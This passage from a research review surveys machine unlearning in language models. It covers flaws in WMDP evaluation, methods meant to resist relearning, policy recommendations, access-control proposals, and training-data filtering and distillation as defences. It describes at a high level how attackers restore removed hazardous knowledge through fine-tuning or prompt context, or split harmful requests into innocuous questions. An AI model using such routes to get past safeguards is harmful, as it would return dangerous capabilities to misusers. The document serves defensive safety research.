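They also found that the result can depend on how a test is scored. WMDP scores usually depend on which answer letter the model rates as most likely, but a researcher can instead compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. The same retrained model could look almost fully recovered on the first measure and much less so on the second. A test can also make unlearning look more successful than it was, if the model fails in that test's format but can still give the information in another.

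Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the different ways people will use it. They acknowledge that they tried only a few unlearning methods, and only on academic datasets. Their experiments show that the flaws exist, but not how many published results are wrong because of them.

The objection is weaker against Deeb and Roger, who designed their test to avoid re-teaching. However, their check used the invented birthdays, and they couldn't run it on historical dates because any ordinary language model has already been trained on many of them. Shared patterns might therefore explain part of the 88% recovery rate, but are unlikely to explain most of it, since the dates of unrelated events give a model little to generalise from.

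### Robustness in 2026

Researchers have since reported some progress, but not all of it concerns relearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies what happens when a developer compresses an unlearned model, rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values to make the model cheaper to run. Most unlearning methods spread tiny changes across billions of parameters, and rounding can erase them. The paper's method, MANSU, first finds the part of the model that contributes most to the unwanted answers. It then changes only about 3% of the parameters and makes each change large enough to survive rounding.

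On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the unwanted material was four percentage points lower after compression, so compression slightly strengthened the forgetting. The MMLU score stayed within three points of the original model's. Results were similar on Qwen-3-8B, an Alibaba model of about the same size. This solves a practical problem, since developers often compress models before releasing them, but compression is a much easier test for unlearning to survive than further training.

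Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, address relearning directly. They try to prepare a model before release so that later training on unwanted material makes little progress. Training works by moving the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error fastest. If the error barely changes in that direction, each step achieves little. For a small step of length $\rho$, the improvement is approximately

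$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{\text{pert}}) \approx \rho\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the error on the unwanted material, $\theta$ is the released model's parameters and $\theta_{\text{pert}}$ is the parameters after the step. The term on the right is the step length multiplied by the steepness of the error surface, so the method tries to make the surface flat around the released model. It also changes how the surface curves, which makes training less efficient.

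Nguyen and colleagues report that models treated in this way better resist relearning after unlearning and mostly keep their general abilities. Their mathematical guarantees assume a simple bowl-shaped error surface, which large language models don't have, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also developed a method that provably slows later training, but they proved that an attacker who knows enough can defeat it and a broad class of similar defences.

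*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the wider field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, reports that researchers still rely on indirect measures that don't verify whether a model's internal knowledge is gone.

Slowing relearning is a more modest goal than removing knowledge, but still useful. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can limit how much training they do, so a long enough delay may be sufficient in that case, though not for open-weight models.

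## What did the authors recommend, and how did safety researchers respond?

Cooper and colleagues advise policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool among several, including acceptable-use policies and licences that restrict what people may do with a model. They ask researchers to stop suggesting that unlearning alone can make a model comply with a law or policy.

### The authors' advice

They want researchers to test a particular method against a specific legal or policy aim. Anyone who claims a method satisfies Article 17 of the GDPR, for example, has to know how courts have interpreted the article and what exceptions it allows. Their examples come from privacy and copyright law. The nearest equivalent in safety would be to test a method against a defined threat, such as a novice trying to grow a particular pathogen, rather than report an average over WMDP's biology questions.

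They also want evaluations to cover the whole system, because most people use a model through a product whose filters and other controls affect what reaches the user. But a filter has to recognise the material it blocks. A company that removes everything about Spiderman from its image generator may still need a filter that can recognise him, and the authors note that the same tension exists in safety.

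The authors think regulators should ask companies for reasonable efforts. If a company has removed the specified data and suppressed related outputs, they would expect a regulator to examine those steps and not to impose massive fines because some output still comes close to the forbidden information. This standard suits copyright and privacy better than weapons, because a court can order compensation for an infringing picture, while a single failure involving a pathogen could be catastrophic. The authors leave it to judges and policymakers to decide what is reasonable in each domain.

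Finally, they warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They borrow an argument from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who described a similar mistake about personal computers in 2002. A computer is useful because it can run almost any program, so nobody can reliably stop it from helping to design a dangerous molecule without also ruining it for other purposes. The analogy is a good argument against promising a guarantee, but it is less convincing against partial measures, because a model's abilities depend on its training data in a way that a computer's do not. Rathi and Radford's models, for instance, lost most of their knowledge of medicine but kept their knowledge of biology.

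The first version of the paper condenses its advice into four questions, which ask whether removal is necessary and whether it is sufficient for a given aim, and then ask the same about suppression. Removal is necessary when a model should never have seen the data, as with child sexual abuse material. It isn't sufficient when the worry is about outputs, because a model trained without any real intimate images can still produce a fake one by combining other things it has learned with a user's prompt. Suppression is necessary whenever outputs are the concern, which covers most safety cases, but it can't prevent someone from using a harmless-looking output to do harm.

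### Has the forecast held?

Cooper and colleagues also think unlearning methods are unlikely to improve significantly soon. They doubt a few more years of research will be enough, and they find it hard to imagine that technical methods will ever wholly achieve what policymakers want. The mismatches support this long-term doubt, since a better algorithm can't decide which parts of chemistry are dangerous, but they give much less reason to expect slow progress on narrower problems, such as making unlearning survive further training.

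Two years later, the forecast seems to have held up fairly well for methods that alter a finished model. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for a method that a developer could apply after discovering a dangerous capability. It had to remove the capability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They tested existing methods on models of up to eight billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and Perl programming. None of the methods met all three requirements. Some edits removed the Perl skill without exceeding the team's limits on side effects, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, conclude that unlearning of this kind "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

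Researchers have made narrower improvements. Sadhu and colleagues report that their method, which still works after the model is compressed, beats the alternatives on the measures they chose. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and don't present it as a complete solution. The forecast is more doubtful for methods that filter the training data or train a new model, because those methods have made more progress.

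### Similar conclusions from safety researchers

The paper's conclusions were less controversial among safety researchers than its title might suggest. In January 2025, a month after the first version appeared, Barez and colleagues reached much the same view. They thank Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the paper's co-authors, for comments, but they don't cite the paper, so they weren't replying to it.

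Barez and colleagues think unlearning is promising for deleting data but much less so for controlling capabilities. They rank its possible targets by difficulty. The effect of specific training examples is relatively easy to remove. General knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. The hardest targets are abilities that arise when a model combines basic skills, such as language and reasoning, because nobody can trace them to particular examples. This ranking closely resembles the other paper's progression from observed information to higher-order concepts.

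They give more attention to conflicts between unlearning and other safety measures. After unlearning removes a model's knowledge of security vulnerabilities, the model may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Repeated unlearning can also do cumulative damage, because each round starts from a model degraded by the previous one. A developer may need several attempts to specify the target, since harmful capabilities can appear in unexpected ways.

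Some of the authors' warnings go further than their evidence. For instance, they suggest that a model made to forget one way of synthesising a weapon might develop new routes that are harder to detect, but they report no experiment in which this happened. They more modestly recommend that researchers identify cases where unlearning works for removing data, and develop other ways of controlling capabilities.

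### Deciding by who is asking

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes access controls as an alternative, on the grounds that danger depends on the user. Wybitul cites both papers for the claim that capabilities are hard to define, to remove cleanly and to trace to particular data. The main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist might both ask it, and unlearning takes the answer away from everyone.

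Wybitul proposes that companies sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, with help from experts, and set a verification requirement for each. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. As the model generates an answer, a classifier checks whether the text falls into a restricted category. If it does and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains which verification would give access. When the classifier is unsure, the system can allow the answer and log it for closer review.

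This would make it harder for someone to split a harmful request into several ordinary-looking questions, because they would need a genuine credential as well as clever prompting. The burden on other users might be small. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. Existing identity services charge less than $2 per user.

The scheme is a high-level proposal and has not been tested in experiments. It takes account of the user, but experts would still have to draw boundaries between categories. Users might well still be able to get Cooper and colleagues' "missing piece", since the details of an ordinary chemical reaction would probably fall into an open category. Wybitul acknowledges that the system would link people's identities to their questions and could exclude legitimate researchers in countries without recognised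 certificates. The scheme also works only if a company runs the model itself.

### Unlearning in the International AI Safety Reports

Cooper and colleagues take their example of an overclaim from the 2024 interim edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. The report's sentence on unlearning is hedged, and Cooper and colleagues object mainly to the idea that unlearning removes capabilities at all.

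In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still describe unlearning as a targeted way to remove harmful capabilities. They write that it can make models "substantially safer" but also takes away some beneficial uses of the same knowledge. They add that current algorithms can lack robustness and have unintended effects on other capabilities.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss proposals to limit what open-weight models know so that harmful fine-tuning fails, and say that this has been "challenging to do robustly". They cite 11 works in support, including Cooper and colleagues' paper, although that paper's main claim is broader and resistance to fine-tuning is a side issue in it.

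In their passage on unlearning, Bengio and colleagues don't mention the paper's central claim, that a capability isn't a well-defined thing to erase. They come close to it when discussing data filtering, where they note that whether a document is harmful depends on context, and that researchers don't fully understand how the contents of training data give rise to capabilities.

### Why open-weight models are different

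The main disagreement concerns open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't carry system-level filters, so developers who build products on them would have to add their own. An honest company may do that, but someone who downloads the model to work on a weapon will leave the filter out, and the original developer can't recall the copies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. Any safeguard shipped with an open-weight model has to be in its parameters, so many safety researchers still want to keep dangerous knowledge out of them.

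O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this by filtering the training data. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. In the stricter version, the team discarded every flagged document. In the weaker version, they did the same for most of training, but in the final stage they restored flagged documents that a second classifier rated harmless. The two-step filter required less than 1% of the computation used for training.

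The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. It then tried to teach the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over as many as 10,000 steps. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as the team's comparison defences, which alter a finished model. The protection isn't permanent, because 300 million tokens is only about a twentieth of one per cent of the original training data, and a well-funded attacker could use more.

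The protection was much weaker when the missing information appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool, because the filtered models could then use it. This supports the worry about ununlearning. The team found that circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, helped to reduce this weakness. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

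Filtering answers the objection that unlearning merely hides knowledge, because it counts as removal as Cooper and colleagues define it. It also weakens the boundary objection, since even a fairly crude list of keywords greatly reduced the hazardous knowledge. But it reduced knowledge of related subjects too, because the list included words such as "pathogen" that occur in ordinary biology, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

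The experiment is weak evidence on whether a model could infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only to 50% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and a far more capable model would be better at such inferences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passes a filter.

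Safety researchers have nevertheless taken filtering seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist tampering, but notes that nobody knows which capabilities it works for. Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, which fits the boundary argument. These endorsements are not entirely independent of the experiment, because Stephen Casper, one of its two lead authors, also belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report and contributed to Barez and colleagues' paper.

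### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who finds a dangerous capability in a finished model. For that case, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose applying unlearning to the model and then distilling it into a new one. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The unlearned teacher may still hold the unwanted knowledge in its parameters, but the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it can learn the useful behaviour without acquiring much of the knowledge that no longer appears in them.

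Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so their method, UNDO, starts with a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer damages the copy by mixing random noise into its parameters, then trains it to match the undamaged model's outputs. More noise makes the forgetting harder to reverse, but the copy then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

Lee and colleagues found that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. They also tested it on artificial language and arithmetic tasks. There, at its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the computation. That much computation is still expensive for a large model. The extra expense is smaller for companies that already planned to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since they only have to add the unlearning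 step.

Wybitul suggests combining UNDO with a technique that confines each restricted subject to its own module, which a company could make available to verified users. This idea is still theoretical.

UNDO addresses the problem of hidden knowledge without requiring the developer to find every hazardous document in the original training data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of that data. But the developer still has to choose what the model should forget, and the student inherits the teacher's mistakes. If the unlearning step also erased introductory virology, the student won't learn it from the teacher. Distillation also doesn't stop a capable student from working out the forbidden material from other facts, or from using it when someone puts it in the prompt.
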